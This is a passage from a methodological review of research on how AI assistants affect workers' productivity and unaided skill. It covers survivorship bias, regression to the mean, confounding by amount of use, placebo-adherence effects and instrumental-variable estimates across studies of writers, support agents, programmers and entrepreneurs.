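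Survivorship bias could produce the whole gap. For example, half of all new users might succeed in 70% of their conversations and the other half in 50%, for an average of 60%. If nobody improved, but a tenth of the first group and seven tenths of the second stopped using Claude within six months, the remaining users would succeed in 65% of their conversations, 5 points more than new users. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and says it cannot observe people who signed up a year ago and have since left. It expects to separate learning from differences between cohorts more cleanly as it collects more data.

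Because the window was only one week, new and experienced users had access to much the same models, so improvements in Claude can't explain the difference between them. METR's follow-up could not rule out model improvements as an explanation.

Even if the gap is due to learning, it does not measure uplift. An expert who could have done a task alone may succeed with Claude nearly every time and gain very little. Anthropic has no record of what its users can do without AI, so it can't tell whether their unaided skill has declined. Time since signing up is also a crude measure of practice, because some people sign up and rarely return, while others arrive with years of experience with rival products.

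In the report, experienced users were more likely to refine their work with Claude over several rounds and less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction. These habits may be what they learned from experience. Anthropic had previously suspected that more sophisticated users would delegate more.

### Effects on unaided skill

Researchers can test part of the skill-decline explanation with randomized trials that give some people AI and then test everyone without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly and had tried AI coding assistants. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solutions. Then everyone took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

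The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (p = 0.010). The paper describes this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The published effect size implies a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 7 points, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. AI didn't save a statistically significant amount of time, although everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

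Random assignment deals well with the difference between early and late adopters in this trial, since keen AI users were equally likely to land in either group. But the trial measured how much people learned about something new in about half an hour, so it can't show whether someone with five years on a project, like METR's developers, loses existing skills. Working faster could also be worth a lower quiz score if the person will never need to use Trio without AI.

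Within the AI group, average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 86% across the six patterns of use that Shen and Tamkin identified. People who asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions did better than those who had the AI write or repair all their code. Each pattern contains only two to seven people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have asked better questions.

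The trial also shows how difficult it is to get an unaided baseline. In the first pilot study, about 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, which had clearer warnings, about 25% did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check compliance. Secret AI use makes both harm to learning and help with the task harder to detect.

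Other experiments suggest that the effect on skill depends on how the AI is set up. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews three that randomly assigned the kind of AI help people received. In one, with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI, compared with students who never had the tutor. Another randomized the type of AI feedback that 329 students received over a semester. Across the three, AI help had both positive and negative effects on unaided skill.

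The mathematics trial shows roughly how much a weaker baseline could distort an uplift estimate. If students who never had AI score 1 on each test, the students given the tutor scored 1.48 with it and 0.83 without it. If researchers had compared only those two scores, AI would seem to raise performance by 78% (1.48/0.83) instead of 48%. The comparison is rough because the practice problems and the exam were different tests, but it illustrates why a trial needs a group that has not been using AI.

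*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles without AI before and after a phase in which they could ask for AI help. The number of requests was not associated with improvement once the researchers accounted for initial ability and independent effort. People who put more effort into solving puzzles by themselves improved more. The first test accounts for differences in initial ability, but participants chose how much effort to make, so motivation could explain part of the result.

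The evidence for longer periods is observational. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Yao linked their records to two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns are consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI to support their practice and excluding those who use it to avoid practising. If so, this is another case of the survival problem, because the skill of contest entrants could hold up even while many other users learned less.

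For its June Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. Of these users, 68% said they learn more with AI, and those who delegated whole tasks most often were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic notes that these are self-assessments and do not rule out skill erosion. Someone who rarely works without AI would find it hard to notice a gradual loss of unaided skill.

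## Skill and seniority in the work itself

Researchers have studied people's skill at their jobs more than their practice with AI, which is a separate trait. Several early studies reported that AI helps weaker or newer workers most. That finding has good support in customer service and some in routine writing, but much less in programming, and at least one trial found the opposite. Several statistical problems can also make novices appear to gain more than they do.

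### The first studies

In early 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals two short writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases and delicate emails (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for the second task. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI. ChatGPT saved 11 minutes on a task that took the control group 27, and raised grades by 0.45 standard deviations.

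With ChatGPT, people who had earned a low grade on their first piece gained one to two points, while those with a high first grade stayed at about the same level. Both groups saved about ten minutes. The correlation between grades on the two tasks was 0.41 in the control group, where better writers tended to stay ahead, but only 0.14 in the ChatGPT group.

Most people with access did little of the second task themselves. A third said they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited, and most of those who edited it spent two minutes or less. Their grades were no higher than those for raw ChatGPT output. The weaker writers' gain was therefore mostly the difference between their own writing and ChatGPT's.

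Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. Most of the company's rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant, built on GPT-3, suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth showed no clear change in output and a small decline in quality. (The 2023 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues had given 14% on average and 34% for novice and low-skilled workers.)

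New agents also gained more than experienced ones. Those in their first month resolved about 0.7 more problems per hour with AI, while those with over a year in the job had no measurable gain. Agents who had AI from their first day resolved 2.5 problems per hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. The developers had given extra weight to top performers' chats when training the assistant, so new agents may have been learning methods that the best agents already knew.

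Managers chose which agents would attend the training sessions and when, so access to the AI was not randomized. Agents who eventually got access had already been resolving 2.0 problems per hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared each agent's performance before and after access, and used agents without access to estimate how performance would have changed anyway. The company had run a small randomized pilot, but the researchers had no records identifying its control group.

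In 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues ran a randomized trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). They recruited 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and gave some of them GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. The 35 people who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the 35 who finished without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8% (confidence interval 21% to 89%). Later studies of broader groups of programmers all found smaller gains, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026).

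Peng and colleagues concluded that less experienced programmers benefited more, and suggested that Copilot could help people start careers in software. Each extra year of experience was associated with about 8 minutes less time saved, but the p-value was 0.063. Each extra hour of programming per day was associated with almost 12 minutes more time saved, with a p-value of 0.017. People who program for more hours a day are not obviously less experienced, so the two results suggest different things about who benefits more. The researchers tested eight traits at once, and none of the results passes a Bonferroni correction.

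### Larger trials with programmers

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave a random selection of developers access to Copilot before the others. Developers who used it completed 26.08% more pull requests per week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

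The estimate is imprecise for such a large study partly because few people used the tool at first. Two weeks into the Microsoft trial, only 8.5% of the developers with access had signed up. Reminder emails raised this to 42.5%, but the control group got access soon afterwards. Output also varied greatly, and many developers completed no pull requests in a typical week.

Only Microsoft supplied data on seniority. Cui and colleagues split its developers in half in three ways:

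| Microsoft developers | Increase in pull requests, first group | Increase in pull requests, second group | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent hires and longer-serving staff | 39% | 13% | 0.21 |
| Junior and senior staff | 40% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Low and high previous output | 33% | 24% | 0.65 |

The abstract of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports greater productivity gains for less experienced developers, but none of these differences is statistically significant. The splits by tenure and seniority also overlap, since recent hires are more likely to be junior, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In the supplement, Cui and colleagues divided the developers into quarters by previous output. From the least to the most productive quarter, the estimated gains were 15%, 53%, 31% and 18%. The first figure should have been the largest if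 AI helped the weakest developers most.

The supplement also contains some evidence for a novice advantage at Microsoft, but it depends on the choice of analysis. The main analysis gives more weight to weeks when many more developers were using Copilot in the treatment group than in the control group. Without those weights, some differences between junior and senior developers become statistically significant.

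A trial at Google found no clear evidence that the benefit of AI depends on seniority. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of the company's engineers the same programming task and switched on AI features for half of them. Those with AI took about 21% less time after adjustment for other traits, though the interval ran from 40% less to 3% more. The researchers had predicted that senior engineers would gain more. The estimate was in that direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.706), and they warned that the trial was too small to settle such questions.

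Engineers who spent at least five hours a day coding saved about 35% of their time with AI, and the others saved about 13%. That difference is only one standard error from zero, but it is in the same direction as the result for daily programming hours in the Copilot trial by Peng and colleagues, so it is a reasonable hypothesis for a larger study to test.

### When stronger workers gain more

The best-supported contrary result is in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave 322 of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a GPT-4-based business adviser through WhatsApp. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been performing below the median beforehand did nearly 10% worse because of the AI, while the others may have done over 15% better.

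The difference between the two groups had a p-value of 0.01 and remained significant after a correction for the other traits that Otis and colleagues tested. The loss among the weaker entrepreneurs was also significant, but the gain among the stronger ones was not (p = 0.07). David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that AI had deepened inequality between the lowest and highest performers, but the evidence that it held back the lowest performers is stronger than the evidence that it helped the highest.

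Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so Otis and colleagues think the difference came from which suggestions people followed. Some advice was generic and could reduce profits, such as cutting prices, while other suggestions fitted the particular business, such as renting out new gaming accessories. An entrepreneur had to tell good advice from bad, whereas a participant in the writing experiment could submit what ChatGPT wrote.

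For several months, a paper about materials scientists seemed to provide much more dramatic evidence for the same idea. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted it in November 2024. It described a randomized rollout of an AI tool to 1,018 scientists at a large American company and reported that they discovered 44% more materials. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, supposedly because the best could judge which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing.

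Economists and journalists cited the paper widely. The February 2025 draft by Cui and colleagues cited it alongside the Kenyan trial as evidence that productive workers sometimes benefit most. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. MIT did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy.

The paper should no longer count as evidence, even as weak support for the explanation of the Kenyan result. Reviews written before May 2025 may cite it as independent confirmation that stronger workers gain more. The statistical checks below would not have exposed the problem, because they all assume the data are genuine.

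### Differences in who uses the tool

Suppose a company offers everybody a tool that makes each user 20% more productive. If 80% of juniors and 50% of seniors use it, the offer raises average output by 16% among juniors and 10% among seniors. Juniors appear to benefit more, although the tool raises every user's productivity by the same percentage.

In their supplement, Cui and colleagues find that being offered Copilot had a larger effect on junior, recently hired and less productive developers. They caution that the groups may differ in how many people adopted Copilot or how much they used it, rather than in how much it helped them.

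By the end of the study, 79% of junior and 74% of senior developers at Microsoft had tried Copilot. If it had a 26% effect for every user, the average effects in the two groups would be about 21% and 19%, so an adoption gap of that size would explain very little. The percentages in the table above already adjust for adoption, but anyone who had tried Copilot once counted as a user. Recent hires were more likely than longer-serving staff to keep using it, so part of the gap between 39% and 13% could reflect people who stopped.

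Differences in use matter much more in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In early 2024, Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year. The fifth of agents with the lowest previous customer ratings used the suggestions in 39.3% of their chats, and the fifth with the highest ratings used them in 18.3%.

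Access to the assistant reduced the time needed to identify the customer's problem by 6.6% for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and 4.0% for the highest-rated fifth. When Ni and colleagues estimated the effect of using the assistant in every chat, the reductions were 16.8% and 18.3%, so the lowest-rated agents no longer gained more than the highest-rated. The middle fifth had the largest reduction by this estimate, at 46.2%.

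Adjusting for use estimates the benefit only for people whom the offer persuaded to use the tool. If half the seniors adopt it, they may be the half with the most to gain, and their average benefit would then overstate what the tool could do for the rest. An employer deciding whether to buy the tool may care more about the effect of offering it, since it can't count on everybody using it. Estimating what a determined user could achieve requires the effect of use.

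### Ceilings and units

On a scale from 1 to 7, a writer who already gets a 6 can gain only one point, while a writer who gets a 3 can gain four. A test with a low maximum score therefore tends to show larger gains for novices, even when experts also produce better work with AI. Time saved doesn't have the same ceiling, and in Noy and Zhang's experiment, strong and weak writers saved about the same number of minutes.

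But the grading scale was probably not the only limit. People who used ChatGPT got about the same grades as ChatGPT's unedited output, so the quality of the model may also have limited the strongest writers. A harder test would reveal any improvement in experts' work that the scale hid. But if the model was the limit, experts weren't producing better work, and they would need a better model or a better way of using it to improve.

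Whether a study measures effects in percentages or absolute amounts can also determine whether it finds a novice advantage. Peng and colleagues appear to have estimated their subgroup differences in minutes. Even if Copilot cut everyone's time by the same percentage, less experienced programmers would save more minutes if they were slower to begin with.

When studies measure output instead of time, percentages tend to make novices' gains look larger relative to experts'. The least skilled support agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues resolved about 0.5 more problems per hour, a 36% increase. The same gain would be 18% for an agent who started at twice their rate. The choice of unit doesn't affect the conclusion in this study, because the most skilled agents showed no clear gain in either.

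### Regression to the mean

A person's score on any one occasion reflects both skill and luck. People who score unusually badly have, on average, had bad luck, so they tend to do better next time, while people who score unusually well tend to do worse. This pattern, called regression to the mean, affects any study that sorts people by a measured score and then looks at how they change.

The control group in the writing experiment shows how large the problem can be. The correlation between scores on the two tasks was 0.41, so somebody who scored one standard deviation below average on the first would typically score only 0.41 standard deviations below average on the second, an improvement of 0.59 without any AI. Somebody who started one standard deviation above average would typically fall by the same amount.

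Suppose AI raised everyone's second grade by 0.45 standard deviations, the average effect in that experiment. The weak writer's grade would rise by 1.04 (0.59 + 0.45), and the strong writer's would fall by 0.14 (0.45 − 0.59). Without a control group, researchers would conclude that AI greatly helps weak writers and slightly harms strong ones, although it helped both equally.

A control group corrects for regression to the mean because its members' luck changes in the same way. Without AI, weak writers improve by 0.59 and strong writers fall by 0.59. Subtracting those changes from the changes among writers with AI leaves a benefit of 0.45 for both groups. The actual experiment had a control group, so regression to the mean can't explain why the correlation between first and second grades was so much lower among people with ChatGPT.

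An analyst must sort the control group in the same way as the group with AI, so that the lowest-rated fifth with AI is compared with the lowest-rated fifth without it, not with everyone without it. The Alibaba study may not have done this. Ni and colleagues report that access to the assistant raised customer ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and lowered them by 0.28 points for the highest-rated fifth. The average effect across all agents was only 0.04 points.

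Regression to the mean would produce this pattern of large gains at the bottom, losses at the top and little change on average. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so luck probably affected which fifth an agent fell into. To estimate the average effect, Ni and colleagues subtract a daily trend common to all agents. If they used the same trend for each fifth, the estimates would mix the effect of AI with the change in agents' luck. Subtracting a separate trend for each fifth, taken from the control group, would remove the problem.

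Outcomes other than ratings are less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers didn't use them to sort the agents. Access to AI shortened chats by 5.9% for the lowest-rated fifth of agents but didn't significantly change their length for the highest-rated fifth. Among the highest-rated agents, it raised the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues found that these agents replied more slowly when they used AI, and suggest that it disrupted their habit of switching between several chats at once. These results are evidence that AI did some harm to the best agents' work, though the harm may be much smaller than the ratings suggest.

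Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by plotting agents' output before and after they got AI. Output rose in the top, middle and bottom thirds, whereas regression alone would have lowered it in the top third. Regression is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but a general improvement over time could have hidden a smaller regression effect. Their comparison by time in the job is more convincing, because an agent's start date doesn't depend on whether they had a lucky month.

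Regression to the mean can't explain the Kenyan result either. It would have made the weaker entrepreneurs appear to improve, but Otis and colleagues found that AI made them do worse than similar entrepreneurs in the control group.

### Grouping people by a predicted score

Some studies have no direct measure of skill from before the trial. An analyst might instead use age, education and job history to predict how well each person would do without AI, and then compare the effect of AI on people with low and high predictions. The obvious way to make these predictions is to fit a regression to the control group, whose members worked without AI.

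*Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2018) shows that this can cause substantial bias. The regression uses each control participant's own result to help predict that result, so someone in the control group who does well by luck gets a higher predicted score. The regression doesn't use the results of people with AI, so their luck doesn't affect their predicted scores.

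As a result, the control participants with low predictions include too many unlucky people, and those with high predictions include too many lucky ones. When the analyst compares them with AI users who have similar predictions, AI appears to help the low group and harm the high group. Regression to the mean produces the same false pattern, but this version arises even in a properly randomized trial.

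Suppose an analyst fits a regression to the results of 50 control participants, using ten traits that have nothing to do with performance. By chance, the regression will still explain about 20% of the variation in those results. If the analyst splits people at the median predicted score, the control participants in the low half will do about 0.36 standard deviations worse than average, and those in the high half about 0.36 better. An AI that had no effect would then seem to help the "weak" half by 0.36 standard deviations and harm the "strong" half by the same amount. With 500 control participants, these false effects would shrink to about 0.11.

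One remedy is to predict each control participant's score from a regression that leaves that person out. Another is repeated sample splitting, which fits the regression to one part of the control group and estimates the effects using the rest. Abadie and colleagues found that both methods worked well in realistic conditions. Measuring skill before the trial is simpler when possible. Noy and Zhang did this with the first writing task.

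### The differences that survive

The evidence that AI helps novices more is strongest in customer support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find this advantage when they compare agents by time in the job, a comparison that regression to the mean can't affect, and it is too large to be explained by differences in use. Agents with less than three months in the job initially followed 37% of the AI's suggestions, while those with more than a year followed 30%, and the gap closed within five months. The main weakness is that managers chose who got access. The randomized Alibaba trial partly makes up for this, since chats there also got shorter mainly among weaker agents.

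Noy and Zhang's finding that weaker writers gained more in quality also holds up, because the study had a control group and measured skill beforehand. But the tasks were short, generic ones that ChatGPT could do almost alone, and weaker writers had no similar advantage in time saved. For programming, the evidence doesn't establish whether juniors or seniors gain more. The developers in METR's study, who knew their projects unusually well, were slower with AI, but familiarity with particular code is different from general skill.

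These results are compatible if the value of skill depends on what people have to do with the AI's output. Someone who can use an answer as it stands gains roughly the difference between the AI's work and their own, so weaker workers gain more. Someone who has to choose between good and bad suggestions, as the Kenyan entrepreneurs did, needs enough skill to judge them. The studies also differed in many other ways, so testing this explanation would require a trial that gives the same people both kinds of task.

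The AI systems in these studies were also much weaker than current ones. If a model writes better than most experts, it could improve their work too, although novices would still have more to gain. Better advice might also prevent the losses among weaker entrepreneurs, because they would have fewer bad suggestions to follow. Skill differences measured with GPT-3 or early Copilot are therefore a poor guide to how large those differences would be with a current model.

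## Amount of use during a study

In a randomized trial of AI assistance, researchers randomly assign access to the tool, but participants choose how much to use it. Using the trial's logs to compare the outcomes of heavy and light users within the AI group is therefore an observational analysis, with the same weakness as comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't.

### Diligence and difficulty

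Suppose a trial tests an AI that has no effect on anybody. Half the participants in each group are diligent and succeed at 70% of their tasks, and the rest succeed at 40%, so the AI group and the control group both succeed at 55%. Within the AI group, however, the diligent participants send 30 prompts a day and the others send 10. Heavy users therefore succeed 30 percentage points more often than light users, and each extra daily prompt seems to add 1.5 points.

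An analyst might drop the light users because they barely tried the tool. The remaining users would have a success rate of 70%, compared with 55% in the control group, so a useless product would appear to raise success by 15 points. Another analyst might keep everyone and control for the number of prompts in a regression. The regression would then show a gain of 1.5 points per daily prompt and a loss of 30 points from access to AI, which must cancel out at the average of 20 prompts because the product has no effect. Both analyses go wrong because they condition on use, which is a post-treatment variable. Diligent people in the control group can't be identified by their use because they have no prompts to count.

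People also send more prompts when they are stuck, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction, against heavy use. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy and take an hour without AI, while the other half are hard and take three. AI cuts the time for every task by 20%, to 48 minutes and 144 minutes. People send 3 prompts on an easy task and 12 on a hard one. The average task without AI takes 120 minutes. Compared with that average, tasks with light use take 60% less time and tasks with heavy use take 20% more. An employer might conclude that staff should stop after a few prompts, even though AI cut the time by 20% on every task.

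Real studies probably contain both diligent people and hard tasks, which can bias the relationship between use and results in opposite directions and cancel out. A flat relationship is therefore no evidence that the amount of use doesn't matter. Results can also affect use, since someone who gives up halfway through a study stops sending prompts. The same problems affect token counts in laboratory trials and heavy users' own reports of how much AI speeds them up.

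### Bradford Hill's case for a gradient

In 1965 the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill published a list of considerations for judging whether an association is causal, including a dose-response gradient. In his example, death rates from cancer rose with the number of cigarettes smoked per day. According to *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, he argued that a gradient allows a simpler causal explanation than its absence would. If light smokers had died more often than heavy smokers, the case that cigarettes were the cause would have required a more complicated explanation.

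A gradient also makes some rival explanations less likely, because a confounder (something that affects both the exposure and the outcome) can produce a gradient only if it increases along with the dose. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, gives non-randomized studies extra credit for a dose-response relationship for this reason. But confounders often increase with the dose. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the example of tuberculosis, which might become more common as people drink more alcohol because heavier drinkers live in more crowded conditions.

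The amount of use is usually confounded in AI studies, because diligence and difficulty are among the reasons people send more prompts. Either would probably produce a smooth dose-response curve even if the AI had no effect. The absence of a gradient is also only weak evidence against an effect. Some causes have a threshold above which more makes no difference, and a single good answer from a model may be all a person needs.

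Hill did not treat the list as a test. Phillips and Goodman (2004) point out in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* that he said no set of rules could settle questions of cause and effect. He also warned against relying too much on significance tests, since systematic error is often larger than random error. That warning applies to usage logs, which can contain millions of prompts, enough to produce a tiny p-value for a relationship due entirely to confounding.

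### Faithful placebo takers

The best-known warning about doses that people choose for themselves comes from the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of drugs to prevent death in men who had survived a heart attack. It randomly assigned 1,103 men to the cholesterol drug clofibrate and 2,789 to a placebo. After five years, 20.0% of the clofibrate group and 20.9% of the placebo group had died, so the drug had no clear effect.

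In a trial of clofibrate, men who took at least 80% of their capsules were less likely to die than those who took fewer, whether the capsules contained the drug or a placebo. In the clofibrate group, 15.0% of the men who took at least 80% died, compared with 24.6% of the others. In the placebo group, the figures were 15.1% of 1,813 men and 28.2% of 882. Without the placebo figures, clofibrate would appear to cut deaths by more than a third when patients follow instructions. Adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial only reduced the gap in the placebo group from 13.1 to 9.4 percentage points.

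Other trials have found the same pattern. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* describes an aspirin trial in which about 5% of the people who took their placebo reliably died, compared with 22% of those who did not. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites a study in which people who took their placebo more reliably had fewer traffic and workplace accidents. A placebo can't prevent a car crash, so people who take it reliably must differ from others in some way that also protects them.

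Part of the gap in the Coronary Drug Project may have come from how the investigators measured the dose. When a man missed a clinic visit, they recorded that he had taken no capsules in the previous months. Men who were about to die missed more visits, so they were more likely to be recorded as poor takers. Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, instead assumed that a man who missed a visit had kept taking capsules at his previous rate, and they excluded men who missed visits for long periods. They also adjusted for changes in health during the trial using inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to people whose behaviour was unexpected given their health records. For example, if a man kept taking his capsules when his symptoms predicted that he would stop, he also represents similar men who did stop. The gap in deaths fell to 2.5 points,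 with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 7.0.

Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, ran a second analysis that accounted for when each man died and estimated a gap of almost exactly zero. The interval ran from −12.2 to 13.2 points, so it still included the gap that the 1980 adjustment had left. They conclude that researchers can make faithful and unfaithful takers comparable with rich data on both groups. The trial had recorded 39 usable characteristics at the start and measured most of them again during follow-up. AI studies rarely record anything similar, such as how difficult each task was proving or how motivated the person was that day.

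Studies of AI assistance also have no placebo. The Coronary Drug Project could expose the bias because researchers could count the capsules taken by men in the control group, whereas people without AI have no prompts to count. The nearest substitute might be another measure of effort available in both groups, such as the number of web searches. If people in the control group who searched more also did better, researchers would have reason to distrust a similar relationship between prompts and performance.

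### Developers' style of use in METR's trial

After METR's 2025 trial of experienced developers, Becker and colleagues asked the participants whether they had used AI as they normally would, experimented with it, or used it as much as possible. Several said that being in a study had sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive. If this overuse explained the trial's 19% slowdown, developers who used AI normally should have been slowed less.

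Becker and colleagues are inconsistent about whether developers who experimented with AI or used it as much as possible were slowed more than those who used it normally. The caption of the relevant chart says they were, the text says the chart shows no clear effect, and a summary table reports a "similar slowdown" in the two cases. The revised version still contains all three statements. The paper classifies overuse as a factor whose effect is unclear, which is the safest reading.

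The data could not have settled the question anyway. If a third of the 246 tasks came from developers who used AI normally, a comparison with the rest would have 80% power only if AI's effects on completion time differed by a factor of about 1.6. Even that is optimistic, because it treats style of use as varying by task when it is a trait of the developer. The developers also described their style after finishing, when those who had struggled might be more inclined to say they had been experimenting.

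The trial also covered a narrow range of doses. Ordinary use of Cursor at the time rarely involved more than a few thousand tokens, so the trial can't show what happens when a developer runs many agents for hours.

### A field study of GitHub Copilot

Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich (2025), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*, measured the amount of use more directly. They observed 22 employees of the software company SAP and had usable task data for 21. Over two sessions, each person did 12 short tasks, including coding, debugging, summarising and brainstorming. Half the participants worked without Copilot in the first session, and everybody had it in the second. The researchers labelled about 66 hours of screen recordings to count the code suggestions each person received and the chat prompts they sent.

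The researchers conclude that moderate use of either Copilot's code suggestions or its chat made people faster, while heavy use, or using both on the same task, reduced the benefit. Tasks without Copilot took 343 seconds on average. Average times were shorter than that for tasks with up to 13 code suggestions and no chat, and for tasks with up to six chat prompts and no suggestions. Above those numbers, most of the averages were longer.

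Hard tasks would produce this pattern even if every prompt helped. The chart compares tasks that needed seven or more prompts with the average of all tasks done without Copilot, many of which were presumably easy. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues think that most people who used both suggestions and chat had been dissatisfied with the suggestions and switched to chat. If so, combined use is a sign that the task was going badly. Many of the averages probably also depend on a handful of tasks, because at most 252 tasks are divided by type of use and then by the exact number of prompts.

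Concluding that suggestions and chat help less together than either does alone also repeats the error of treating "significant in one group but not in the other" as evidence of a difference. Suggestions alone and chat alone were each significantly faster than no Copilot (p = 0.02 and p = 0.002), and combined use was not (p = 0.56). But the estimated time saving for combined use was about 20%, and direct comparisons found no significant differences between the three ways of using Copilot.

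The regression behind these results also includes two kinds of post-treatment variable. One is the number of suggestions and prompts. Including it means comparing tasks with and without Copilot as if both had involved the same number of prompts, which is impossible for anyone who sent prompts. The other is how demanding people rated each task afterwards. If Copilot saves time by making work less demanding, adjusting for that rating removes part of its benefit from the estimate.

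Between the two sessions, participants recorded 445 tasks from their normal work and used AI on about 27% of them. They rated the tasks with AI as more mentally demanding than the others. But in the sessions, where the researchers chose the tasks, using only suggestions or only chat was associated with a lower perceived workload. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that switching between tasks and tools raised the load on normal days. People may also have turned to AI when the work was hard, and the same kind of selection makes the prompt counts difficult to interpret. The study is useful for forming hypotheses about switching between tools, but it doesn't show how many prompts are too many.

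### Random assignment as an instrument

Researchers can still learn something about the effect of use from random assignment, provided they never compare heavy users with light ones. Assignment changes how much people use AI and is unrelated to their diligence or the difficulty of their tasks. Economists call such a variable an instrument. Researchers compare everyone offered AI with everyone not offered it, then divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in average use.

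If use is a yes-or-no matter, the result is the complier effect:

complier effect = effect of the offer / difference in the share using AI

The first section used this kind of calculation to correct METR's result from 19% to roughly 25% longer. Permission to use AI made no difference on tasks where developers would have avoided it even when allowed, or used it even when forbidden. The whole measured effect must have come from the remaining tasks, called compliers, so the effect on them is the average effect divided by their share of all tasks. This assumes that no developer would use AI only when it was forbidden.

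Use usually has more than two levels. In 1995 the economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens worked out what the same calculation gives when the dose can be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to J:

(difference in average outcome) / (difference in average dose) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_J·d_J

Here d₁ is the average effect of going from a dose of 0 to 1, d₂ is the effect of going from 1 to 2, and so on. Each effect is averaged over the people who would reach the higher dose with the offer but not without it. If p_j is the proportion of people who would reach dose j only with the offer, the weight w_j is p_j/(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_J). Angrist and Imbens called this weighted average the average causal response. This interpretation assumes that the offer never makes anybody use less AI.

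For example, suppose that nobody in the control group uses AI. In the group offered it, 80% of people use it for at least one hour a day, 40% for at least two hours and 20% for three. The first hour raises a person's test score by 10 points, the second adds 4 and the third takes away 2:

| Step | Proportion reaching it | Effect of this hour | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 hour | 80% | +10 points | 57% |
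| 1 to 2 hours | 40% | +4 points | 29% |
| 2 to 3 hours | 20% | −2 points | 14% |

The offer raises the average score by 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 9.2 points and average use by 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.4 hours. The average causal response is 9.2/1.4, or about 6.6 points per hour.

The average of 6.6 points per hour is correct but easy to misuse. Multiplying it by three gives about 20 points for three hours of AI, but the true figure is 12. The average also doesn't show that the third hour does harm. A tool that added 6.6 points in every hour would have produced the same trial result, so a trial with a single offer cannot distinguish a constant effect from one that changes with use. Finding the shape of the curve requires at least two offers that change use by different amounts, or random assignment of the dose itself.

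Dividing 9.2 points by 0.8, the proportion who used AI at all, gives 11.5 points, the average benefit to users from the amount of AI they chose to use. This is often the more useful figure, but it can be interpreted this way only when the control group doesn't use AI.

### When the offer matters in other ways

These calculations rely on the exclusion assumption, which is that the offer affects results only by changing the measured dose. This is often plausible in a drug trial with a convincing placebo, because patients don't know which group they are in. But people always know whether they have AI, and someone told to work without it may try harder to prove a point or may lose interest. Murray and Hernán warn that instruments are especially doubtful when participants know their treatment and people in every group could obtain it, and both are usually true of AI.

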